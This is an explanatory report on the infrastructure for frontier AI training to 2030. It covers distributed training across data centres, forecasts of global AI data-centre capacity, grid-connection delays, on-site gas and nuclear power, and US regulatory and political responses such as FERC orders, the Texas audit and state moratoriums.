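Bandwidth is a much bigger obstacle than distance. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links carrying 6 petabits per second would send them in 190 milliseconds, and the signal would take another 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. The total of 214 milliseconds is just under the limit, so the run would take at most five extra days. On an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, a single exchange would take 32 hours.

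Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips. That estimate covers fibre and switches but omits the optical transceivers at the ends of each link. The design needs roughly 350,000 transceivers, which would add $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each, still a small amount compared with the cost of the chips.

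The batch size is a weaker assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, while the AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step would last about 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.21 seconds would nearly double the run's length. More fibre and overlapping the exchange with computing would reduce the delay. But the example is deliberately demanding, because it assumes that all the compute goes to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Much of the compute would probably go to generating training data and to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which are both easier to split between sites.

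### Exchanging less data

Developers can also make the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters. A later version splits the model into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's newest version, which also removes the need for sites to keep pace with each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that breaks down catches up later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue without failed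 chips.

In simulations reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training with this method across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In other tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on standard benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

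A 12-billion-parameter model is 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example. The Google team found that the method performs better relative to conventional training as models grow, but the team's published comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters. A frontier developer that used the method would be risking a very expensive run on that trend continuing at larger sizes.

### What companies have done so far

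Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini across several data centres, as *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one company coordinated across many sites. Neither disclosure shows how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighbouring buildings. In a test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

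Microsoft has gone furthest in building infrastructure for training across distant sites. In November 2025, it announced a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, with more sites to follow. A signal takes about six milliseconds to travel that distance each way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for spreading out. In it, Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft executive, said that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no other company had reached Microsoft's scale. The announcement did not name any model trained across both sites.

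Groups without a large data centre have trained models over the open internet. The best known of these models is INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained across three continents. The compute used in such projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to match the compute of a frontier developer this decade.

### Why developers still prefer large campuses

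Spreading a run across several sites adds long links that can fail, and it complicates the software that schedules work and saves progress. Each site needs its own permits and construction workers, and fibre that crosses state lines needs permits too. A single campus is also safer against changes in training methods, because it can run anything designed for separate sites, whereas a future method that needs constant communication might not work across several sites. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, has said that its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

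The main reason to spread a run over several sites is electricity. Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, and utilities are wary of building for one huge load that might disappear if its owner went bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each location and to link sites only when no single one is large enough. The biggest campuses planned for 2028 have 2 to 3 GW of facility power, so a run of 5 to 10 GW in 2030 would more likely use a few very large campuses than 23 small ones.

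## How much AI data-centre capacity will the world have by 2030?

The world will probably have 100 to 140 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2030, measured as facility power, up from about 44 GW in late 2026. In theory, that is enough for ten or more simultaneous training runs of 5 to 10 GW each. Published forecasts range more widely, from 48.5 to 240 GW, mainly because they differ in whether they cover only AI or all data centres, and in whether they give capacity or annual electricity use.

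The best-known forecasts come from the IEA. *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) forecast that all data centres would consume 945 TWh in 2030, and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) revised this to 950 TWh. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* gave roughly 1,000 TWh in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). EPRI and Epoch AI forecast AI capacity alone, in the white paper that also contains the 4 to 16 GW range for training runs. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) added up the AI sites for which they found public evidence in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*.

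| Forecast | Published | Region | Figure for 2030 | Covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | World | 945 TWh | All data centres | Server shipments |
| IEA | Spring 2026 | World | 950 TWh, of which 465 TWh for AI-focused sites | All data centres | Server shipments |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook* | November 2026 | World | 1,000 TWh; 240 GW | All data centres | Server shipments, satellite images |
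| EPRI and Epoch AI | 2025 | World | Over 100 GW | AI | Extrapolation |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | 2025 | US | Over 50 GW | AI | Extrapolation |
| Xie and colleagues | November 2026 | World | 48.5 GW; 250 TWh | AI | Disclosed sites |
| Xie and colleagues | November 2026 | US | 35.3 GW; 177 TWh | AI | Disclosed sites |

### Average draw and capacity

The IEA's figures for data-centre electricity use and capacity are consistent with each other. The 950 TWh it projects for 2030 equals an average draw of 108 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that the agency expects the world's capacity to double from 120 GW today to 240 GW by the end of the decade. The average draw in 2030 would therefore be 45% of installed capacity, about the same share as now.

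Data centres use less than half their capacity partly because, as the IEA notes, owners install servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. Growth lowers the share further, because analysts count capacity at the end of the year but energy over the whole year. If capacity doubles in four years, it averages about 220 GW during 2030, and 108 GW is 49% of that. Xie and colleagues model the gradual installation directly by giving each new site a period over which it reaches full load. Their figure of 250 TWh implies average use of 59% of the capacity they count.

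The 108 GW is the average draw of all data centres, while EPRI's figure of over 100 GW is the capacity of AI sites alone, so their similarity is a coincidence. A fair comparison converts the IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres, an average draw of 53 GW, into capacity. If those sites use 60–80% of their capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, they need 66 to 88 GW. At 45%, they need 118 GW. The two forecasts agree if AI data centres use about half their capacity.

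### AI or everything, servers or buildings

News reports sometimes confuse AI sites with data centres in general. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, an article from Turkey's public broadcaster, gives the capacity of the world's data centres as 17 GW, then as 120 GW in the next paragraph. The 17 GW figure is the combined capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite.

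AI is projected to account for most of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030, but only about half of the total that year. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation by an IEA analyst, projects that the electricity use of AI-optimised data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, while that of conventional ones will rise by 40%. A forecast for all data centres therefore includes a large, slower-growing part that has little to do with AI.

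Figures for AI's share of the growth also depend on what counts as AI. In April 2025 the IEA attributed almost half of the increase to 2030 to accelerated servers (those with AI chips). In November 2026 it attributed about 75% to AI-optimised facilities, according to Asianet Newsable. The earlier figure left out the cooling and networking that the servers need. The IEA put this other equipment at around 30% of the increase in its April 2025 forecast, and conventional servers at around 20%. If the 30% is split in proportion to the two kinds of server, AI's share in that forecast was already about 70%, close to the later figure.

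Capacity estimates also depend on whether they count only IT power or the whole facility's power, which includes cooling and losses. The IEA expects the industry to install around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. With Epoch AI's multipliers for other IT equipment, cooling and losses, those servers need 32 GW of facility power. News reports of the *World Energy Outlook* don't specify which kind of power the 240 GW refers to. If it is IT power, the facility figure would be 20–40% higher.

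### Forecasting from server shipments

The IEA starts from market researchers' projections of how many servers the industry will make and ship over the next five years. It then estimates how much electricity data centres will use with those servers running. This method excludes announced projects that have a site but will never get any chips.

The result depends heavily on the shipment projections, which may be too cautious. The IEA projects that annual shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, the power needed for each quarter's new chips has been growing about 80% a year. Each newer chip draws more power, but that explains only part of the difference.

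Three quarters of the additional 120 GW the IEA forecasts is for AI. Adding that 90 GW to the 44 GW of AI capacity in late 2026 gives 134 GW. If AI capacity kept growing as fast as it apparently did over the past year, from 30 to 44 GW, it would reach about 205 GW at the end of 2030. The IEA expects slower growth because it thinks shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment will last for years. If manufacturers clear those shortages sooner, its forecast will be too low.

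The agency also publishes three alternatives to its central forecast. The 2035 figures below are from the April 2025 version:

| Case | What it assumes | Consumption in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and bottlenecks | Just under 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, with bottlenecks easing | Over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI, met with more efficient models and equipment | About 970 TWh |
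| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | About 700 TWh |

In the IEA's original Lift-Off case, data-centre electricity consumption triples from its 2024 level to about 1,250 TWh in 2030, while in the Headwinds case it levels off at around 700 TWh. If data centres use 45% of their capacity, that is roughly 315 and 180 GW respectively for all data centres. In its 2026 update, the IEA moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for 2030 because the shortages limit how fast anyone can build. It sees more uncertainty after 2030.

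*Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research company BloombergNEF, gives a much higher figure for 2035, 2,354 TWh, which is also above the IEA's Lift-Off case. BloombergNEF describes this as a quadrupling. At a steady growth rate over ten years, that means doubling by 2030, much as the IEA expects. The two forecasts differ mostly over the 2030s, when growth slows sharply in the IEA's Base Case.

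### Counting construction sites

Another approach is to list the data centres that companies are building or planning. The IEA lists 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and expects them to reach about 50 GW once finished. Xie and colleagues identified their sites in a different way and reached a similar total of 48.5 GW for 2030.

One estimate for 2030 starts from a list of 9,946 data centres, compiled from company websites, government documents, grid records and other public sources. The list includes 181 sites with specific evidence of AI use, such as AI chips or buildings designed for them. These sites were used to train a statistical model that identifies likely AI sites from features such as liquid cooling and very high power per rack. Doubtful sites count only partly towards the totals, and early-stage projects are discounted because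 they may never be built. The result for 2030 is 391 AI sites, which make up 4% of the facilities on the list but 29% of their power capacity.

Both counts leave out whatever companies have not disclosed or have not yet planned. A large site takes only a few years to build, so one still unannounced in late 2026 could open before the end of 2030. Disclosure matters a lot in China, where Xie and colleagues find only 2.5 GW of AI capacity in 2030, using 15 TWh a year. In April 2025 the IEA expected the annual electricity use of all Chinese data centres to rise by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. If AI accounted for only a quarter of that increase, it would still be nearly three times what Xie and colleagues find.

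Epoch AI's list now covers 46% of the world's AI compute. If the IEA's 93 sites cover the same share when they reach 50 GW, the world total will be roughly 109 GW. The uncertainty in that share makes the range 63 to 167 GW. Some of the 93 sites may open after 2030, which would lower the total for that year, while sites not yet started that open by then would raise it.

### Why grid requests exaggerate growth

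The largest figures for future data centres come from requests to connect to the grid. In December 2024, large customers in Texas had asked for 63 GW, and about three quarters of the projects were data centres. According to the IEA, the total reached 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Texas alone had requests for nearly twice the data-centre capacity that the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030. Xie and colleagues count only 12.1 GW of AI capacity in the state in 2030.

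Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, and the wait can last five to ten years, so a developer who needs one site may apply in several places and build wherever power comes first. Each application adds to the total capacity requested, and a single planned gigawatt can be counted three or four times. Other applicants have neither a customer nor the money to build, and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Developers who do intend to build may still request more power than they will use in the first years.

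Requests to the utility Ohio Power fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a special tariff for large customers. BloombergNEF cites the tariff as an example of rules that make applicants put money at risk through fees, deposits or minimum bills. Some applicants who dropped out may have had serious plans but been unwilling to take on the cost. Ohio's reduction also can't be used to discount requests everywhere. A similar percentage cut in Texas would leave about 100 GW, more than the state's record demand.

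Lists of projects that have passed the early stages are more useful. The commercial data centres planned worldwide at the start of 2026 would at least double global capacity if all were built, which is about the growth the IEA forecasts. But companies will cancel some of them, as Chinese developers recently did with many projects, and will announce others.

### Spending and expert surveys

Company spending provides another estimate of capacity. The largest cloud companies and "neo-clouds", which mainly rent out AI chips, plan capital spending of $715 billion in 2026, according to the IEA. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. If all the money went into such data centres, it would pay for 14 to 18 GW. Five years of spending at that level would add 72 to 89 GW to the 30 GW that existed at the end of 2025, giving 102 to 119 GW at the end of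 2030.

That calculation is crude because some of the money goes to other things, and companies pay for chips and buildings months or years before using them. Prices can also change quickly. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so higher spending partly reflects higher prices. But spending has been growing fast, so holding it level for five years is a cautious assumption. The estimate is a reason to take totals above 100 GW seriously, because if costs stayed the same, the world could reach them without increasing annual spending.

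The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters what share of US electricity AI would use by 2030, and their median answer was 7.4%. If the US consumes about 4,500 TWh that year, somewhat more than now, AI would use 333 TWh, or 38 GW on average. If data centres run at 60–80% of capacity on average, this would require 48 to 63 GW of capacity, in line with EPRI's forecast of over 50 GW for the US.

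The surveyed experts' forecast of 333 TWh for AI in the US in 2030 is high compared with the IEA's forecast for all US data centres. In April 2025 the IEA expected these data centres to use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, which implies a total of about 425 TWh. AI would have to use 78% of that total to reach 333 TWh, whereas the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use about half of data-centre electricity worldwide. AI's share is probably higher in the US than elsewhere, but hardly by that much, so the surveyed experts seem to expect faster growth than the IEA does.

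Survey respondents can consider factors that a model of chips or buildings leaves out, such as a fall in investment or a change in regulation. But the median doesn't show what they assumed, and many may have relied on the same published forecasts, so the survey's agreement with EPRI is weak confirmation.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of computers' electricity use have been badly wrong before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could use half the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the internet's share was about 1%. The article had relied on estimates by Mills that assumed far too much power for each machine. Today's forecasts also multiply the number of machines by the power each uses, but analysts can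 check the result against manufacturers' specifications, building permits and satellite images.

Efficiency was the other reason that growth fell short of some expectations. According to the IEA, efficiency gains in the early 2010s offset most of the effect of growing use of computing equipment. Companies can't repeat all of those gains. An older data centre that lowers its PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but the best large sites are already at 1.1 to 1.2, and no site can go below 1.

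The IEA's recent forecast has been accurate so far, but only one of its six years can be checked. In April 2025 the agency forecast that data-centre electricity consumption would grow by about 15% a year from 415 TWh in 2024, which implied 476 TWh in 2025. It now estimates that consumption in 2025 was 485 TWh, within 2% of the forecast. Because the IEA produced both figures, comparing them would not expose a mistake that affects both. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, about double the 25% a year needed for it to triple by 2030.

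The hardest thing to forecast is how much people will use AI. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. Ten billion simple text queries a day, even at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. By the IEA's rough estimate, a task that an agent completes in several steps of reasoning uses about 50 watt-hours in the chips alone, or about 120 with the rest of the data centre included. At that rate, the 465 TWh forecast for AI-focused data centres in 2030 would cover about 10 billion such tasks a day, a little more than one for each person on Earth, with nothing left for training. If the energy per task keeps falling steeply, people and companies will have to use AI many times more than that to need all the forecast capacity.

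## Can the electricity be supplied in time, and will communities allow it?

Electricity shortages will probably delay many data centres before 2030 without stopping the industry's growth. AI companies can pay far more for power than most other customers, and some now build their own gas plants instead of waiting for the grid. Public opposition is a growing obstacle, mainly for sites that companies want to open at the end of the decade. In 2026 New York paused large new data centres, Texas stopped approving grid connections for them, and in November voters elected several governors who had promised further pauses.

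### From a site to a live connection

A company can build a large data centre in about two years, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, as Anthropic noted in 2025, so utilities and equipment makers had little reason to prepare for a surge. A new site goes through these steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to connect.
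2. The grid operator studies how the new load would change power flows and what upgrades it would require. At PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, this takes about two years, according to UA.News' *US grid operator proposes speeding up new connections*.
3. The utility builds any new substations and lines. IFP, a US think tank, describes ten-year delays in getting permits for new transmission lines.
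4. The utility or the developer installs transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages the site uses. Delivery once took 24 to 30 months and now takes four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.
5. Power plants have to generate the extra electricity, and new plants wait in a queue of their own. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, as the magazine Works in Progress reports.

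Some of these steps overlap, since a developer can order transformers while the study is still going on. In crowded markets the whole process takes five to ten years, and Europe's older data-centre hubs, such as Dublin and Amsterdam, are among the slowest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), US projects move faster than those in most other countries. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

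Waits to connect new power plants to the grid may be getting shorter. In October 2026 an official at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, said that connecting now takes 375 days at best and two years or more in bad cases, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. The 55-month median probably reflects plants that applied under older rules.

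### Will power halt growth before 2030?

TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* presents the pessimistic case, citing the insurance broker Howden and the research firm Gartner. Howden found that US data centres' demand for power has grown 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown 2% a year. Gartner warned in June 2026 that the growth in demand could halt new construction by 2030.

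The "10x" compares growth rates, which makes the shortage sound worse than it is. Data centres used about 5% of US electricity in 2025, so 19% annual growth in their demand takes roughly 1% of the country's supply, or half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, by 2030 data centres would need nearly 90% of what the grid adds each year, leaving very little new supply for anyone else. Howden's figures therefore point to a serious squeeze at the end of the decade, not a tenfold shortage now.

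Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues the opposite, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Its main reason is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

The cost share is easy to check. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for a data centre with its chips, a kilowatt costs about $9,000 a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years. A site that runs at 70% of capacity uses 6.1 MWh a year for each kilowatt. That gives:

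| Electricity price per MWh | Electricity cost per kW per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (roughly the Texas wholesale average) | $184 | 2% |
| $60 | $368 | 4% |
| $100 | $613 | 6% |
| $200 | $1,226 | 12% |

The buildings last longer than five years, so electricity's true shares of the total cost are slightly higher, but still small. Suppose the owner of a 1 GW site can either wait for grid power at $30 per megawatt-hour or start at once with on-site power at $100. Five years at the higher price would cost an extra $2.1 billion. Leaving the finished site idle for three months would waste about the same amount.

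This shows that companies can afford expensive power, but not that anyone can supply it in time. The price PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325, the maximum allowed, for 2028/29. The 2028/29 auction still left PJM 6.8 GW short of its reliability target, according to Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. It attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026).

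Crosier and colleagues, who work on financial mathematics and energy, explain why high prices may bring too little new supply. A power plant is slow to build, and an investor can't get the money back if demand falls short of the forecast. Each new plant also lowers the price the investor's other plants earn. Past a certain point, building more reduces the investor's revenue even while demand for electricity is rising. The argument is weaker where an AI company signs a long contract for a plant's output or builds the plant itself, because the company then bears the risk.

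Their model of the Texas grid also suggests that other users would lose electricity to data centres. In its most extreme version, nobody builds new supply, data-centre demand grows by 6 GW a year and other demand grows by 3% a year. Wholesale prices then double in ten years, to about $60. By the model's formulas, data centres' consumption rises from 8 to about 40 GW, while everyone else's falls from 55 to about 23 GW. Households and factories would be unlikely to give up that much electricity at that price, so the real price would probably go much higher. AI companies could still pay it, but voters would object long before prices rose that far.

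RAND's *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (2025) examines how much electricity the US can supply. It starts from existing plans to expand generation and proposes a measure of capacity that can be compared directly with load. Such a measure is needed because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which can't produce power on demand.

The US added 51 GW of power capacity in 2024, according to an OpenAI letter to the White House described in OilReview's *США проти «електронного розриву»* (2025). As a rough estimate, if grid operators can count on 40% of such additions at peak times, four years of them would supply about 80 GW, less whatever old plants close. That would be enough for EPRI's forecast of just over 50 GW of US AI capacity in 2030, much of which is already running, but not for the 121 GW that the research company Rystad Energy expects US data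 centres of all kinds to add from 2027 to 2030. Rystad's forecast is very high, since the IEA expects about that much growth worldwide.

Limited power supply is more likely to slow the growth of AI capacity than to halt it. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, mostly for lack of electrical equipment. Yet the world's AI capacity grew by about half over the past year. Keeping up that pace will depend increasingly on getting power without waiting in the interconnection queue.

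### Gas plants on site

The quickest way to get power is to burn gas at the data centre. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site online in 122 days. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site turbines, according to TechRadar. Microsoft has a deal with the oil company Chevron for up to 2.67 GW of gas power at a 2 GW campus near Pecos, Texas, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. The extra capacity presumably lets some generators stop for maintenance while the rest power the campus.

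Large gas turbines now take five to seven years to arrive, according to Crosier and colleagues, so one ordered today would come after 2030. Some developers are using smaller machines instead. SpaceX's campus near Brownsville, Texas, will start with 35 mobile turbines totalling about 750 MW, which will run until eight large permanent turbines replace them. A campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County has a permit for 210 gas engines totalling 709 MW, less than half of what it needs, and an application for 620 engines totalling 2.6 GW is pending. The developer is constructing all ten buildings without waiting for the larger permit, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*.

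Of the 24 GW of on-site gas capacity with permits in Texas, only about 3 GW is operating or under construction, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects. The rest is waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead. The IEA found the same gap in satellite images, and its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow progress to technical and financial hurdles. One technical hurdle is that an AI data centre's power draw can swing widely within moments, faster than gas plants can easily follow, so owners add batteries to smooth the load.

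Burning gas on site also pollutes the air nearby. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis after the company installed turbines there. By August 2026 xAI had begun removing 69 turbines that lacked permits, ahead of a permanent 1.2 GW plant, according to another edition of Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. On-site gas generation is also noisy and leaves operators dependent on the price of gas.

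### Solar with batteries, and nuclear

Solar farms are quick to build, but they produce on average only a fifth to a quarter of their rated power. Running a 1 GW data centre on solar power alone would take about 5 GW of panels, covering 100 square kilometres or more, and at least 16 GWh of batteries to get through a night. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, this would add about $8 billion, or 18%, to the $45 billion cost of the data centre. A company could afford that, but several cloudy days in a row would empty the batteries. Solar power is more useful for saving fuel at a site that also has gas or a grid connection.

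Nuclear plants run day and night, but few can start before 2030. Three closed American reactors are being brought back into service: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they have a capacity of a little over 2 GW. They avoid part of the grid-connection queue by taking over other plants' grid rights. Duane Arnold is using rights from a solar plant, for example, and Crane has received some from a gas and oil plant.

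New reactors will take longer. According to the IEA, data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026. Amazon hopes to buy 960 MW from 12 of these reactors, but they may not operate until the mid-2030s. New reactors will therefore add very little to the 2030 total, however much companies pay for their power.

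### Cutting load at peak hours

Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand peaks, usually on very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to use less power in those hours could therefore connect without waiting for new plants. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could free 76 GW if data centres reduced their yearly energy use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, though in practice they would make partial cuts over more hours.

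A 1 GW site costs $9 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of its computing would cost only about $23 million. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that users might notice slower and less reliable AI services during a heatwave. Training runs are harder to interrupt because they need steady power for weeks, though a company could pause experiments first. The 76 GW is also a national total, and spare capacity in one state doesn't help a site in another if the transmission lines between them are full.

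Companies have started to accept such terms. OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia would buy 3.2 GW from the local utility, which may cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand is high, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

Grid operators are also proposing rules for flexible service, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes two of the proposals. PJM would connect customers sooner if they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed to do so would lose the service for 120 days, and for good after a second failure. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US, proposes a service that cuts a customer off whenever the local price exceeds $25 per MWh. Wholesale prices average about $30 in neighbouring Texas, so a $25 limit could leave expensive chips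 idle for much of the year, and few AI companies are likely to want it.

### New rules for the grid

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large electricity users. The orders covered five subjects: faster studies, protecting other customers from the cost of upgrades, generation at data-centre sites, services for flexible users, and studying power plants together with the large users near them. The operators had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation and 60 days to respond to the orders.

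FERC's six show-cause orders on large loads did not by themselves change any connection rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Grid operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days (McGuireWoods). Most filed their proposals in mid-November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

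Under its proposal, PJM would study data centres and new power plants together in a 12-month process. The first application window would open in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first results would therefore come around the end of 2028, and any construction would come after that. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW, so most of that growth will have to go through the existing process.

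FERC's powers are limited because states decide where data centres may go and what retail customers pay. In October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power first to large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Large data centres have also created a new risk to the grid, because many can disconnect at once. On July 22, 2026, a transmission line in the PJM region tripped, and data centres drawing nearly 4 GW in total switched to backup power. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, so the sudden drop in demand caused sharp swings in voltage and frequency, though no major damage to the grid's reliability. PJM has since proposed "ride-through" rules, which would require large computing sites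 to stay connected during brief disturbances. Sites could still cut their load at peak hours, since those cuts are planned and made on the operator's instruction.

### The Texas audit

FERC's orders did not cover Texas, which runs most of its own grid. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections until the state had audited the projects awaiting them, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Requests to the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had reached 474 GW, more than five times its record demand. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, which delayed on-site gas plants too.

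BloombergNEF estimated that the pause on connections put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). That pipeline includes many projects that would have been late or cancelled anyway. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts only capacity that Rystad expects companies to finish. It finds that a new pause on permits lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, and that pauses sustained for another year would delay more than 10 GW. Rystad's figures are therefore the better guide to how much computing capacity the pauses will delay.

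Texas's environmental regulator resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, and the first permit apparently went to SpaceX's $24 billion Brownsville project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. Cleanview expects the regulator to approve another 6 to 10 GW of on-site gas before Gina Hinojosa takes office as governor on January 19.

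Hinojosa has promised a longer pause, until the legislature passes protections for residents. But she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*). About 25 GW of data centres are under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW have permits, according to Modo Energy, a research firm cited in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. A long pause would most affect a further 90 GW that have only been announced or are still in grid studies.

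### Moratoriums and the November elections

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres. It applies to projects that need more than 50 MW (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) and lasts one year (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). In early December, a law with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

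Most restrictions are local. At least 18 cities and towns in Colorado have moratoriums, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). Local opposition disrupted at least 45 US projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. That count includes delays as well as cancellations, and a developer that loses one site may build at another.

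Opposition to data centres became a national issue in the November elections. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres (The Straits Times, *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*). In an ABC News poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*).

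States with 41% of planned US data-centre capacity will have governors who could pause construction, according to Thomas's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (2026). One of these governors, Deb Haaland of New Mexico, has promised to order a pause on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). But among the 34 elected governors in Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), more support rules or conditions on development (59%) than bans or moratoriums (35%).

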